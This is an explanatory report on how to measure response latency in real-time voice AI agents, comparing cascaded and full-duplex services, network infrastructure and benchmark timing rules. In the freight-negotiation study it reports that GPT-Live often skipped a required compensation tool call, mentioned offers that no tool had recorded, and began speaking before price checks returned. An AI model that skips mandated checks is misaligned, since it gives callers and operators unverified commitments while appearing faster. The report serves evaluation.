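Tool calls are also harder to discard than drafts. Deepgram's agent held back its audio until the turn was confirmed, but it ran tool calls as soon as the language model produced them, so it could hang up or book an appointment after hearing only half a sentence. Deepgram has added a setting that delays a chosen tool until the end of the turn and discards the call if the user continues. A retailer could let its agent check delivery slots early and apply this setting to tools that change an order.

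Phonic's *The speech-to-speech model company* advertises Phonic-1 as the only speech-to-speech model that can call tools while the caller is speaking, with larger models acting as supervisors that help with tools and reasoning. It also advertises a 600 ms response without saying where the company measured it. Phonic's *Tools Overview* explains that the service normally runs tools as soon as possible to cut latency, but in LiveKit's plug-in for Phonic, developers have to allow each tool to run while the caller is speaking.

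Phonic has also published a demonstration in which Phonic-1 took 1.1 seconds and GPT-Live took 15.7. This is a vendor's comparison with a competitor, and early tool calls alone are unlikely to explain the gap. They could save 14.6 seconds only if the lookup took at least that long and Phonic-1 started it 14.6 seconds before GPT-Live did. The rest of the gap could come from how GPT-Live was set up, since developers choose the text model behind it. A buyer could check by giving both systems the same tool with a fixed delay.

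A system can also start reasoning early without calling a tool. Hu and colleagues describe KAME, in which a larger language model sends suggestions to a full-duplex speaking model and updates them every 100 to 500 ms. The speaking model is trained to base its speech on these suggestions, so it can have part of the larger model's answer before it starts to speak.

### A fast speaking model with a slower one behind it

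Large language models handle difficult tasks better than speech models that are fast enough for live conversation, so many systems pair the two. In GPT-Live, audio streams through the voice model while delegated work runs on a separate path, as OpenAI describes in *Continuous voice interaction with GPT‑Live*.

OpenAI has not published how the two models communicate, but Hu and colleagues describe their own design. Their full-duplex front model listens and writes the agent's words, which a synthesiser speaks. When a request needs a tool, the front model outputs a special token to start the handover, then a filler such as "Let me pull that up." After the filler, the system sends the user's transcribed words to the back model, a text model that calls the tools and writes a reply. The system inserts this reply into the front model's text stream, and the front model repeats it word for word. Hu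 and colleagues trained the front model to do this without major changes to its architecture.

They tested the design on simulated customer-service calls, using two back models of different sizes. The figures below measure the time from the end of the caller's speech to the system's text output, so they exclude voice synthesis. Filler times cover only turns that needed a tool, while answer times cover all turns.

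| | Smaller back model | Larger back model |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the filler | 0.80 s | 0.72 s |
| Median time to the first content | 2.80 s | 3.14 s |
| Tasks completed | 40.4% | 57.3% |

The larger back model completed many more tasks but took about a third of a second longer to answer, while the filler came about as quickly as before. The NVIDIA system completed fewer tasks and was slower than OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2, which completed 68.1% of the tasks in the same test and reached its first content in a median of 1.65 seconds. The NVIDIA system is slower partly because its back model receives the request only after the filler, which lasts about a second, and its front model waits for the complete reply before it starts to speak. Hu and colleagues had not tried to optimise this delay. Sending the request when the filler starts would probably save much of that second, but the transcript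 might then be incomplete, because the filler also gives the recogniser time to finish.

Training the front model to hand over requests also made it more likely to speak during natural pauses. In a test with recordings of real conversations, it began its turn in 68.2% of pauses, compared with 53.2% for the same model without this training. Hu and colleagues think that more training data with natural pauses would fix this.

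When a tool runs in the background, the system also has to keep track of it, because the model may call the same tool again if the caller hears nothing and says "Hello?" Google Cloud's *Asynchronous function calling with Gemini Live API* recommends that applications ignore a repeated call while the first is pending, where the use case allows it. Repeating a lookup does little harm, but repeating a refund would be a real problem.

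### One question, five ways

Suppose a customer calls the retailer and asks, "Could you bring my parcel on Thursday morning instead, please?" The question lasts 4 seconds, and the words "Thursday morning" end at 3.2 seconds. The agent has to check which delivery slots are free. The durations here are invented but close to figures from the studies above:

- The detector confirms the end of the turn after 600 ms of silence.
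- The recogniser delivers each word 300 ms after the caller says it, or needs 300 ms for the whole recording if it starts after the turn.
- The lookup takes 1,000 ms.
- The language model and synthesiser take 500 ms to produce the start of the answer.
- Transport adds 200 ms in total.

All the times in the table run from the end of the caller's speech to the moment the caller hears the agent.

| What the system does early | First sound | First content |
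|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,600 ms | 2,600 ms |
| Transcribes during the silence | 2,300 ms | 2,300 ms |
| Also starts the lookup and the draft during the silence | 2,000 ms | 2,000 ms |
| Also starts the lookup while the caller is speaking | 1,200 ms | 1,200 ms |
| Transcribes during the silence, then plays a filler from a fast front model | 1,100 ms | 2,300 ms |

In the fourth row, the system has the words "Thursday morning" by 3.5 seconds and starts the lookup then. The result arrives 500 ms after the caller stops, and the answer is ready 500 ms after that. Only this version meets the retailer's 1.5-second target, although the target was meant for answers without a lookup. The front model in the last row needs 300 ms after the end of the turn to produce its filler, and it does not make the answer arrive sooner. If the lookup also started early, a one-second filler would delay an answer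 that was ready at 1,200 ms until 2,100 ms.

Suppose the caller hesitates after "Thursday morning" and spends the last half second saying "no, Friday" in place of "instead, please". The early lookup for Thursday starts at 3.5 seconds, just as the correction begins, and the recogniser delivers "Friday" at 4.3 seconds. If the system then drops the first lookup and starts another, the caller hears the right answer 2,000 ms after finishing, the same delay as with no lookup during the speech. The early lookup, which saved 800 ms when the caller's first words were right, has only wasted a query here.

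A less careful system might build its answer from the first lookup that returns. The caller would hear about Thursday after 1,200 ms, which would score better on a test that measured only delay. It would be even worse if the early call had moved the delivery instead of checking for free slots. The parcel would already be booked for Thursday, and the agent would need a second call to change it, perhaps after the customer had received a confirmation for the wrong day.

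The caller paused for 300 ms before "no", which is less than the 600 ms of silence the detector needs to confirm the end of a turn. If the pause had lasted 700 ms, the detector would have confirmed the turn, and the correction would have come as a barge-in, with an answer about Thursday already on its way.

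## Finding out what a commercial real-time service includes

A retailer that builds its own voice agent chooses when to start a lookup and whether to play a filler. If it buys a real-time service, the provider has already made many of those choices and has added a network, servers and often a second model. A quick answer shows that the whole service worked well for one caller, but it is weak evidence that the speech model is fast or capable. Another part of the service may have saved the time, and a different model may have worked out the answer.

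The last column of the table considers what would happen if another company ran the same speech model on its own servers.

| Layer | Effect on the wait | After a move to another host |
|---|---|---|
| Media routing | Sets much of the transport delay and the time to connect | The new host's network replaces it |
| Stateful streaming inference | Lets the model process most of a question before it ends | The model can still stream, but the new host needs its own serving software |
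| Turn-detection defaults | Add a fixed or variable silence before the answer | A separate detector's settings stay behind, but timing learned in training moves with the model |
| Delegation to another model | Delays the first content while the second model works | Moves only if the new host connects the same second model |
| Fillers | Shorten the wait for the first sound | Learned habits move, but fillers triggered by the service do not |
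| Spare capacity | Keeps requests from queuing | Depends on the new host |
| Undisclosed components | Unknown | Unknown |

### How OpenAI carries the audio

OpenAI's engineers have published two accounts of the company's voice service. The first, *How OpenAI delivers low-latency voice AI at scale* (Zhang and McDonald, May 2026), explains how audio gets from a user's device to the servers. The service uses WebRTC, an open standard for live audio and video that browsers and phones already support.

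WebRTC conventionally gives every session its own port, a numbered entry point on the server. Tens of thousands of public ports are hard to secure, and they suit cloud systems badly because those systems constantly add and remove servers. Every packet in a session also has to reach the process that holds that session's encryption keys. OpenAI's solution splits the work between relays, which only forward packets, and transceivers, which manage the sessions:

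1. The user's device sends a setup request, which OpenAI steers to a nearby group of transceivers. One of them creates the session and returns a relay's address and a short identifier containing routing information.
2. The device sends its first packet to the relay, with the identifier inside.
3. The relay reads the identifier, forwards the packet to the right transceiver and remembers the route for later packets. It never decrypts the audio.
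4. The transceiver decrypts the audio and passes it on towards the model in a simpler internal format.

OpenAI has placed relays around the world so that a user's audio spends less time on the public internet before it enters the company's own network. This reduces delay, packet loss and variation in packet arrival times, though the relay adds one forwarding hop. Zhang and McDonald do not report how many milliseconds the relays save or the hop adds. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip to a server 8,000 km away takes at least 80 ms, however fast its model is.

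A provider can replace this layer without changing the model. OpenAI used LiveKit before building its own WebRTC infrastructure, according to BlogGeek.me's *WebRTC for Voice AI*.

The second account, *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026), was published in August and covers GPT-Live. It describes WARP, a set of changes to WebRTC that cuts the round trips needed to connect from six to one. On a line with a 100 ms round trip, that saves half a second. The saving comes once per call, so it affects tests that time the first answer from the moment the user presses the button, but not tests that time later answers. OpenAI published WARP as open specifications, and developers have already added it to two widely used WebRTC implementations, so competitors can use it too.

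### The dispute over WebRTC

Luke Curley, who wrote WebRTC servers at Twitch and Discord, responded to the May account in moq.dev's *OpenAI's WebRTC Problem* (2026), which argues that WebRTC is a poor fit for voice AI. WebRTC drops late audio to keep a conversation moving, but Curley would rather wait an extra 200 ms than have a model answer a question with parts missing. He adds that a system that generates 8 seconds of speech in 2 seconds could send the audio early, so that the listener's device has a buffer against network trouble. With WebRTC, the service has to hold each packet until it is time to play it. Curley also counts at least eight round trips to start a session. He recommends WebSockets, a simple persistent connection that works with ordinary web infrastructure, or QUIC, a newer protocol that connects in one round trip.

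Sean DuBois replied in the Hacker News discussion *OpenAI's WebRTC problem*. DuBois founded Pion, the open-source WebRTC software that OpenAI uses, and helped develop OpenAI's service (Hart, 2025, *OpenAI & WebRTC Q&A with Sean DuBois*). He wrote that users want instant responses, and that sending speech early wastes bandwidth when they interrupt. He added that newer models produce speech in small steps as the conversation develops, so there is less to send early, and that WebSockets would leave developers without WebRTC's echo cancellation. He also rejected the figure of eight round trips.

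In a longer copy of the Hacker News thread, one commenter replies that a service could limit the waste by sending about one second of speech at a time. On connection time, DuBois says newer techniques need only one round trip to set up the WebRTC session, but concedes Curley's point that a separate exchange has to come first. Uberti and Malkani describe a later OpenAI feature that sets the connection details in advance, so a session can start with a single packet. Curley's criticism was therefore reasonable for standard WebRTC, but much of what it says about connection time no longer applies to GPT-Live.

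Neither man published a measurement of how often dropped audio spoils an answer, and DuBois wrote that few people ask for an experiment on it. During a test, a poor connection could lower a service's accuracy as well as its speed, and the tester would mistakenly attribute this to the model.

### Keeping the model supplied with audio

In OpenAI's older voice services, the large model could not start until a detector signaled the end of the user's turn. GPT-Live's servers instead feed audio into the model continuously and keep the processed conversation in memory throughout the call, which engineers call stateful inference. When the user stops talking, the model has already processed nearly everything they said.

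Keeping a conversation on one server causes problems when the server has to shut down or the conversation outgrows the model's memory. Uberti and Malkani's system prepares a second copy of the model, loads the conversation into it, runs both copies in parallel and switches over when the new one is ready. Without this, the caller could hear a pause while a new copy processed the whole conversation.

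The switch can also affect which parts of the conversation the model can still use. OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* gives the model's default limit as 128,000 tokens. Once a conversation fills 90% of that, a replacement starts with the original instructions and at most 8,192 tokens of history, some of which may be summarized. A short test call would not reach this point. Another host could choose a different rule, which would leave the same model with different history late in a long call.

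OpenAI also rewrote the software that handles live audio, moving it from Python to Go. The new system's 95th percentile for smoothness of frame delivery matched the old system's median. Any model that streams audio could benefit from such a change.

Before the launch, OpenAI sent a growing share of real ChatGPT voice sessions to both the old and new systems, while users heard only the old one. A supporting component reached its limit earlier than OpenAI had expected from load tests, so requests queued and delays grew. Routing sessions to distant servers also added delay. Uberti and Malkani concluded that capacity depends on more than GPU speed, because every open call also needs processors and network paths that can keep each frame on schedule.

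Spare capacity matters even more for models that handle separate requests, such as the text model behind GPT-Live. In the simplest queueing model, with one server and random arrivals and processing times, the average time to get a result is *S*/(1 − *u*), where *S* is the average processing time and *u* is the share of time the server is busy. If *S* is 300 ms, a request takes 600 ms on average when the server is busy half the time and 1,500 ms when it is busy 80% of the time. Large providers spread requests over many servers, so delays stay short until the servers are closer to full capacity. Still, a test run at a quiet hour could make a service look faster than it will be when the retailer's customers call.

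Providers can also sell priority processing. OpenAI's guide to delegation recommends that developers consider a "priority" tier for calls where delay matters, if their model and project have access to it. BlogGeek.me's *OpenAI just changed how Voice AI is built*, written after an interview with Uberti, reports that GPT-Live's design needs more computing capacity because it runs a voice model alongside a text model.

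### Default settings for turns and fillers

Two services may wait for different lengths of silence because they are configured differently. In OpenAI's Realtime API, which serves the GPT-Realtime models, a silence-based detector is on by default, and the sample configuration in OpenAI's *Voice activity detection (VAD)* waits for 500 ms. Developers can instead choose a detector that estimates from the user's words whether they have finished. It waits longer when this is uncertain, up to 8, 4 or 2 seconds depending on the setting, according to *Class RealtimeSession.TurnDetection.SemanticVad*, a reference page for OpenAI's Java software. Gemini Live also detects speech automatically by default and lets developers change the sensitivity, according to Google's *Live API capabilities guide*.

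If a tester leaves one service at 500 ms and sets another to 200 ms, the second has a 300 ms advantage with no change to either model. That is the smallest difference the retailer cares about. The second service may also interrupt more callers, but a comparison of delays alone wouldn't show that.

GPT-Live has no separate detector in its audio path, so the voice model controls when it speaks. Much of that timing would therefore be part of the model. The Qwen models that Chang and colleagues converted had learned a delay before speaking from their training conversations.

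GPT-Live's fillers come partly from the model and partly from the service. When the voice model hands over a request, the service can prompt it to briefly acknowledge the request. If the developer's application runs the background work, the developer can delay that prompt, by 800 ms in OpenAI's example, and cancel it by sending an empty update. Two developers who use the same models could therefore report different times to first sound, even if their answers arrive at the same time. The model may speak without being prompted, so cancelling the prompt does not guarantee silence.

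### Which model did the thinking

In ChatGPT, the user's choice of reasoning level determines which model works behind GPT-Live-1. At launch, the Instant setting used GPT-5.5 Instant, and the Medium and High settings used GPT-5.5 Thinking with matching effort. OpenAI said it would keep updating this background model as it released new ones. Tests of ChatGPT's voice feature in July and December may therefore give different results even if the voice model is the same.

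Developers have more choice of backend model, including models from other companies. OpenAI's guide suggests starting with GPT-6 Luna and trying GPT-6 Sol for harder tasks. LiveKit, which offers GPT-Live through its own interface, uses GPT-5.6 Luna in its sample code. Two developers who copied these examples could therefore both report results for "GPT-Live-1" after testing different pairs of models.

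To keep the second model's delay short, OpenAI's servers open a session with the text model and load the conversation so far when a voice session starts, so the first request does not have to wait for this setup. They keep that session open throughout the call. Uberti and Malkani also adjusted how long the text model reasons, how much it writes and how many times it exchanges data with tools. These savings apply only when OpenAI manages the background work. If the developer manages it, which is the default, the developer's application has to keep its own connections open and prepare requests in advance.

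The backend also affects accuracy. In the September launch announcement, OpenAI said that GPT-Live-1 ranked first on Tau3, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, when paired with GPT-6 Astra at medium effort. For tests of tool use with hesitant speakers, it paired the voice model with Terra at low effort. The announcement doesn't specify a backend for the measurement of reply speed, so OpenAI may not have measured the best task score and the reply speed on the same setup. The advertised price of $0.05 a minute covers only the voice model, so a ten-minute call costs 50 cents plus the cost of the backend.

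Safety tests also use this pairing. OpenAI's system card for GPT-Live reports results with delegation switched on, "matching the deployment context". That makes sense for judging ChatGPT, but a developer who connects a different backend cannot assume the same results.

### What product names leave out

ElevenLabs sells Eleven Realtime, launched in October 2026, as a speech-to-speech model. Kim (2026) states in *Introducing Eleven Realtime* that it is a cascade of components tuned to work together. ElevenLabs calls it a speech-to-speech model because customers send and receive audio and select a single model name, and because testers can measure it on the same leaderboards as native speech models. The label fairly describes how a developer uses the product, but it does not mean that Eleven Realtime is a native speech model.

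The results also show that a cascade does not have to be slow. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis tested both versions, Max and Mini, on 1,000 spoken reasoning questions. Max answered 98.8% correctly and began speaking after 0.57 seconds on average, while Mini answered 75.9% correctly and took 0.62 seconds. Kim does not say where the timing started or ended. The figures cover only the first audio, so they don't show whether Max begins with filler while it works out the rest.

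ElevenLabs' *Cascaded vs Fused Models* explains that part of this speed comes from running its speech components together, so audio and text do not cross a network between them. A developer who bought a similar recogniser and synthesiser from two companies might not get the same speed. Neither document names the language model inside Eleven Realtime, so it is hard to say how much of the 98.8% is due to ElevenLabs' own work.

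Google's names are more informative, but they can still cause mistakes. Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking reasons in the background at a level the developer chooses, while the ordinary Gemini 3.8 Live has no such setting. Google warns that Extended Thinking may still be working when it sends its end-of-turn message. A test program that treats that message as the end of the answer could miss the part the user was waiting for.

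Other parts of a service may affect the wait even if they aren't mentioned in any description of the model. For example, OpenAI monitors GPT-Live's output as it speaks and can steer the model towards a safer response or end the conversation. OpenAI doesn't say in the launch announcement whether these checks add delay.

### Why timing the answers cannot separate the layers

The two invented services described earlier each answer 1.2 seconds after the user stops. Service A spends 200 ms on the network, 300 ms on end-of-turn detection and 700 ms on its model, while service B spends 100, 800 and 300 ms. B's model would answer in 800 ms with A's network and detector, and A's model would take 1,600 ms with B's.

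A tester outside the service can measure only the total delay, *T* = *N* + *D* + *M*, where *N* is the delay from the network, *D* from the detector and *M* from the model. Many splits give the same total, since moving 50 ms from *M* to *N* leaves *T* unchanged. More calls would make the estimate of *T* more precise but would not narrow down the split. Statisticians call this an identification problem. It gets harder when stages overlap, because speeding up one of them may not shorten the total.

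To learn more, the tester has to change the setup or get timings from inside the service. Measuring the round trip to the provider's nearest server gives part of *N*, but not any travel time inside the provider's network. OpenAI's Realtime API lets developers switch off the detector and mark the end of the turn themselves, which removes most of *D*. GPT-Live has no separate detector to switch off, so *M* includes the time it takes both to decide to speak and to work on the answer.

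Providers can struggle with this too. During GPT-Live's silent test, Uberti and Malkani found that some of OpenAI's metrics mixed different sources of latency, and that averages hid badly performing servers. They also found configuration differences between the tested and deployed systems. OpenAI then added more detailed measurements, which outside testers do not have.

### Comparing services and comparing models

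A buyer has good reason not to care about any of this. The retailer should test the whole service, including its network, detector, settings and background model, because that is what it can buy and what its customers will hear.

Good serving is also an achievement. Yi Zhang, who co-wrote OpenAI's May account, explained on WebRTC.ventures' *WebRTC Live #114* that poor infrastructure makes even the fastest model feel slow. One commenter in the Hacker News thread reported running about 6,000 voice conversations a day on a cascade. The commenter said that at 1,200 to 1,500 ms between turns, users became confused, interrupted the agent and abandoned conversations, while at about 700 ms the experience was "approaching" acceptable. The team achieved part of this reduction by running its language model and some tool calls before users had finished speaking. This is one anonymous account, but it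 shows why an operator would value faster serving as much as a faster model.

The objection fails when someone uses a service's result to make a claim about its model. If a company concludes from GPT-Live's speed that full-duplex models are faster than cascades, it is crediting the design with savings that may come from OpenAI's relays and servers. The same mistake would mislead a company that planned to run an open model itself, because it would not get the original provider's network or spare capacity. The right comparison depends on the question:

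| Question | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Which service should answer the retailer's calls next month? | Whole services, set up as the retailer would use them |
| Would a different backend give better answers? | The same voice model with each backend |
| Does full-duplex training make a model respond faster? | Models on the same hardware, without the public network |
| Would a model stay fast on the retailer's own servers? | The model on those servers, with the expected number of calls |
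| Why did a service become slower last week? | Timings of each component, which only the provider may have |

GPT-Live makes the second comparison fairly easy. Developers can store a conversation and start several new sessions from the same point, each with a different backend. In OpenAI's example, the recording ends after a caller identifies an order, and every new session then receives the same request to send the order to the caller's office. The voice model, original instructions and earlier conversation stay the same, so differences in the answers are likely to come from the backend if there are enough trials, run at similar times. To compare voice models, developers have to create new sessions instead of copies, because copies always use the original voice model.

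## Measuring the wait the listener hears

The retailer is choosing between whole services, so it needs to know how long its callers would wait with each one, timed the same way. Published figures rarely provide this because companies and researchers start and stop timing at different points, so the following three figures could all be right. OpenAI published a response latency of 0.798 seconds for GPT-Live. Agora's *OpenAI Didn’t Publish GPT-Live’s Latency. So We Measured It* (2026) gives about 1.1 seconds for the ChatGPT app on a phone. Popoca Moran and colleagues measured a median of 2.4 seconds in their automated freight calls.

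Testers can time a system with a client clock, which measures the wait where the user hears it, or a server clock, which uses the provider's own timestamps. The retailer needs a client clock, and the freight study, published in November 2026, shows how to set one up and how much difference it makes.

### What published figures measure

Voice frameworks report their own latency. LiveKit's *Data hooks* defines it as the time from when the user stopped speaking to when the agent began responding. The caller waits longer than the reported time, because the framework can detect the end of speech only after the audio reaches it, and it stops timing when it releases its first audio, which still has to reach the caller. *A Guide to Core Latency in AI Voice Agents (Cascaded Edition)*, from the telephony company Twilio, distinguishes the "platform turn gap", which leaves out travel over the internet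 and the telephone network, from the "mouth-to-ear turn gap", which includes it. Its median targets for a new agent are 885 ms for the first and 1,115 ms for the second, so a company could truthfully advertise the same agent with either number.

The first audio that a service sends may also be silent. In *Multi-Turn Eval*, the public code for Daily's voice benchmark, kwindla measured the silence at the start of each model's audio. It averaged 82 ms for Ultravox 0.7, 341 ms for GPT-Realtime and 478 ms for Grok's real-time service. A program that stopped timing when the first data arrived would understate the wait for Grok's speech by almost half a second.

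Early answers can also distort the average delay. According to *Decoupling Turn-Taking from Semantics* (2026), Full-Duplex-Bench counts any response that starts before the end of the user's turn as a delay of zero. Suppose an agent answers three questions after 900 ms each and starts answering a fourth 300 ms before the user finishes. This scoring gives an average of 675 ms. Leaving out the early answer and reporting it as a false start gives 900 ms.

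The system in *Decoupling Turn-Taking from Semantics* averaged 181 ms on this benchmark, but in a separate test it needed an average of 596 ms of processing before starting an answer. The paper attributes the low benchmark figure partly to the scoring rule. *M3-DuplexBench* (2026), a multilingual test of full-duplex models, also warns that counting early speech as a response lowers the measured latency.

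Nygate (2026), in *Mouth-to-Ear Response Latency for Conversational Voice Systems*, proposes a common definition of response latency to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. The proposal is an early draft and has not been adopted as a standard. It defines latency as the time from when the caller's last sound leaves the test computer to when the first sound of the answer reaches it. If the answer arrives before the caller finishes, the latency is recorded as a negative number. Testers may measure elsewhere, such as in a telephone company's recording, but they have to state where, because each place adds different delays.

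### Fixing the two ends of the wait

Before running any calls, a tester has to decide where the wait starts and ends. The start is easy to fix if the caller's speech is a recording, because the tester can mark the last sound in the file beforehand, as Popoca Moran and colleagues did for every recording. Nygate rules out using a VAD to find the start during the call, because a VAD takes time to react and the result would leave out that time. Moving the mark later for safety also shortens the measured wait, so adding 200 ms to the mark lowers every reported latency by 200 ms.

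The end of the wait is harder to locate because synthetic speech often fades in over tens of milliseconds. In the freight study, a 20 ms frame counted as speech if its volume reached a fixed level. Nygate proposes that testers locate the start of the answer with three different thresholds and publish the spread of the results. The spread is small when speech starts abruptly, but it can be the largest source of uncertainty when speech fades in slowly.

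The tester also has to decide which sounds count as an answer. Popoca Moran and colleagues joined stretches of speech less than 0.3 seconds apart, then measured the wait until the first stretch that lasted at least 0.6 seconds. They skipped stretches shorter than 2 seconds that contained only a brief acknowledgement, such as "ok". They also recorded the time to the first sound of any kind.

This rule can make a system look slower or faster than it is. Pipecat sometimes opened with "Perfecto, Carlos" and paused briefly before continuing. The opening was part of the answer but too short to qualify, so Pipecat looked slower. A filler such as "let me look that up for you" would be long enough to count as content. Nygate times the first sound, whatever it is. If a silence of more than 150 ms follows within 2 seconds, the tester also reports when the last unbroken stretch of speech in that window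 began. This method treats an ordinary pause between sentences like the pause after a filler, so a tester should report both times and listen to a sample of the answers. Agora suggests adding a third time, when the answer is complete.

Many telephone agents also greet the caller, and the test program has to ignore the greeting. Nygate describes a test in which the program mistook an 800 ms greeting for the answer and reported a latency of −2,085 ms instead of the true 900 ms.

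### Playing the same caller to every agent

Popoca Moran and colleagues work for Freight Technologies, whose software negotiates prices with trucking companies over WhatsApp. If there is no agreement after 30 minutes, a voice agent phones the trucking company and continues the negotiation in Spanish. The researchers built three versions of this agent. The Pipecat and LiveKit versions were cascades with the same Deepgram recogniser, language model (GPT-4.1 mini) and ElevenLabs voice. The third used GPT-Live for the conversation and passed tool calls to GPT-4.1 mini. All three had the same instructions, trip details and four tools, including one that checked a price before the agent offered it. Other settings stayed at their defaults.

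A program called a test harness played the trucking company's part and recorded and timed both sides of the conversation. One of the researchers recorded 47 lines with a headset microphone, and the team converted them to telephone quality. The harness played them in five scenarios of eight turns each, with callers who included a cooperative one, an aggressive haggler and one who gave long amounts and corrected himself. In 6 of the 40 turns, it chose between lines by fixed rules, such as whether the agent had already offered 18,000 pesos.

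Recordings are useful because a person says a sentence differently each time, and over hundreds of calls that variation could be as large as the differences between the agents. However, a harness responds less appropriately than a person. This one played the next line after 2 seconds of silence from the agent. GPT-Live sometimes paused that long in the middle of an answer, and in 22 cases it resumed just as the next line began.

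The researchers ran 90 calls with each agent and, before looking at any latencies, checked that every line had played and received an answer. Two Pipecat calls, five LiveKit calls and eight GPT-Live calls failed these or other checks. The researchers removed each failed call and the matching calls for the other two agents. That left 77 calls per agent, with 558 measured responses for Pipecat, 536 for LiveKit and 563 for GPT-Live.

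Removing matching calls keeps the comparison balanced, but it also drops calls in which an agent never answered. The retailer should count those calls separately because they have no delay to include in the median.

### Timing on one clock and checking the harness

The harness sent the caller's audio and received the agent's on the same computer, so the same clock timed the start and end of the wait. It scheduled each 20 ms frame relative to the start of the call so that small delays did not accumulate.

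Providers' timestamps are a poor substitute. GPT-Live gives a start and end time for each word, but these show the word's position in the session's audio rather than when the listener hears it. They also ran fast, gaining 811 ms over 119 seconds in a typical call, or about 7 ms per second. The error within a 3-second response is only about 20 ms, so Popoca Moran and colleagues used the timestamps only within single responses. OpenAI's guide to evaluating voice agents notes that the service's audio messages carry no timestamps, so its example programs place the agent's speech on a local timeline.

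A two-track recording also puts both speakers on one timeline. Daily's *Benchmarking LLMs for Voice Agent Use Cases* describes recording the user on the left track and the model on the right, then finding each stretch of speech with a voice activity detector (VAD). The VAD works in 30 ms pieces, which limits precision to about 30 ms. Daily also adds a short beep at the start of each model response so testers can check that the tracks are aligned.

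To check their harness for consistent errors, Popoca Moran and colleagues tested it on a simulated agent that started to speak at a known time after each line. They used delays of 300, 1,000 and 2,500 ms, loud and quiet voices, and a soft "mm" before the sentence, across 240 turns on each agent's audio path. On Pipecat's path, the harness typically measured a true delay of 1,000 ms as about 958 ms. They attribute the 42 ms difference to two slightly different rules for when speech begins. The largest error in any turn was 86 ms, less than half the 200 ms margin they had chosen for comparing agents.

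GPT-Live's path gave nearly the same errors, while LiveKit's added 229 to 320 ms, depending on the condition. Most of LiveKit's error was the time its audio took to travel to a cloud server and back, about 255 ms, which a caller using that server would also experience.

### Separating transport from processing

Once the harness works, the tester can look for the causes of the wait. For each response, Popoca Moran and colleagues used this formula:

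observed wait = inbound transport + processing + outbound transport

Inbound transport runs from when the caller actually stops speaking to the time the framework records as the end of the caller's speech. Outbound transport runs from when the framework releases its first audio to when the harness receives it. Processing is the time in between.

If the caller's last sound leaves the harness at 0 ms, Pipecat's median stage times put its record of the end of speech at 186 ms, after inbound transport. Processing takes another 2,414 ms, so Pipecat releases its first audio at 2,600 ms, and outbound transport takes 3 ms, so the audio reaches the harness at 2,603 ms. LiveKit's medians for the same three stages are 423, 2,440 and 214 ms, which total 3,077 ms. Both totals are 13 ms below the median waits in the table because the medians of separate stages need not add up to the median of the whole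 wait.

| Median time | Pipecat | LiveKit | GPT-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed wait for content | 2,616 ms | 3,090 ms | 2,445 ms |
| Inbound transport | 186 ms | 423 ms | Unknown |
| Outbound transport | 3 ms | 214 ms | 71 ms |
| Wait without transport | 2,414 ms | 2,440 ms | Unknown |
| Framework's own figure | 2,371 ms | 2,417 ms | None |

LiveKit callers waited 474 ms longer than Pipecat callers at the median. Without transport, the gap was 25 ms, with a 95% confidence interval from 107 ms slower to 43 ms faster for LiveKit. The interval fits within the 200 ms margin, so the researchers treated the two cascades as equivalent in practice.

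The frameworks' own latency figures were 9% too low for Pipecat and 22% too low for LiveKit. A buyer relying on them would have seen a difference of only 46 ms between the two. Pipecat might lose its advantage in deployment, however, because a retailer would probably run it on a server and connect it to the telephone network.

"Transport" is also a slightly misleading label for part of this delay. Pipecat's audio never left the computer, so travel is unlikely to have taken 186 ms. The framework probably recorded the end of speech late. Similarly, audio took 137 ms to reach LiveKit's server in the harness check, compared with 423 ms of inbound transport in the calls. Moving the server closer would therefore save less than the full 637 ms.

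### Marking responses that use a tool

Popoca Moran and colleagues counted a response as using a tool if the agent made any tool call during it, even after starting to speak. They then compared the median waits for responses with and without tool use.

| | Pipecat | LiveKit | GPT-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of responses with a tool call | 65% | 65% | 33% |
| Median wait without a tool | 1,807 ms | 2,110 ms | 2,145 ms |
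| Median wait with a tool | 2,811 ms | 3,231 ms | 3,069 ms |
| Difference | 1,004 ms | 1,121 ms | 924 ms |

For every agent, this delay is larger than the difference in overall median between any two agents. Speeding up the order lookup could help the retailer more than changing frameworks.

Pipecat was faster than GPT-Live both with and without a tool, but slower over all responses combined, because two-thirds of its responses were in the slower group, compared with one-third of GPT-Live's. This kind of reversal when groups are combined is called Simpson's paradox.

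GPT-Live used tools less than the other agents partly because it skipped calls it should have made. It offered non-monetary compensation aloud as often as they did, but called the tool for offering it only 31 times, compared with 122 and 123 times for the others. In 61 of its 77 conversations, it mentioned at least one compensation that the tool had not recorded, compared with 16 conversations for Pipecat and 20 for LiveKit. Skipping a required check makes an agent look faster, so a tester should compare the number of tool calls as well as the delays.

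In 79 of the 121 responses that depended on a price or compensation result, GPT-Live also began speaking before the result arrived, by a median of 653 ms. The researchers therefore made a second comparison, in which they measured the wait for such responses until the result arrived. This raised GPT-Live's median from 2,445 to 2,541 ms and Pipecat's from 2,616 to 2,624 ms.

### Reporting typical and slow responses

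A median can hide slow responses. LiveKit's end-of-turn detector usually waited 578 ms, but in 31% of responses it predicted that the caller had not finished and waited its maximum of 2.5 seconds. If the maximum were 5 seconds, the median wait would hardly change, but almost a third of the answers would take far longer. The study therefore also reported the 95th percentile, the wait that 95% of responses stayed under. It was 4,554 ms for Pipecat, 4,630 ms for LiveKit and 4,814 ms for GPT-Live. All three exceed both the retailer's 3-second limit and the 4-second threshold that the researchers took from the virtual-reality study. Fewer than 30 responses per agent were slower than these figures, so these percentiles are less certain than the medians.

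Agora also found a reason to look beyond the median. Its engineers played recorded speech to a phone through an artificial mouth, 30 times for each version of ChatGPT's voice feature. GPT-Live's median response was only 205 ms faster than that of the older Advanced Voice Mode, but its 90th percentile was about 1.2 seconds, compared with 2.3 seconds. With 30 trials, the three slowest responses largely determine each 90th percentile. Agora sells network services for voice agents and tells readers to discount its emphasis accordingly.

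A reported percentile may also describe averages of test runs rather than individual answers. OpenAI recommends calculating the average latency of each test run, then reporting the median and 90th percentile of those averages. A spoken filler counts as an answer. Suppose every run is a call with seven answers after 1 second and one after 5 seconds. If all the answers count, each call averages 1.5 seconds, so the 90th percentile of the averages is 1.5 seconds. The 90th percentile of the individual answers is 5 seconds, because one answer in eight is slow. OpenAI's averages include only answers that arrive before a deadline, so a 4-second deadline would exclude the slow answers and reduce the reported latency to 1 second. OpenAI's example programs report late answers separately, and a reader needs both numbers.

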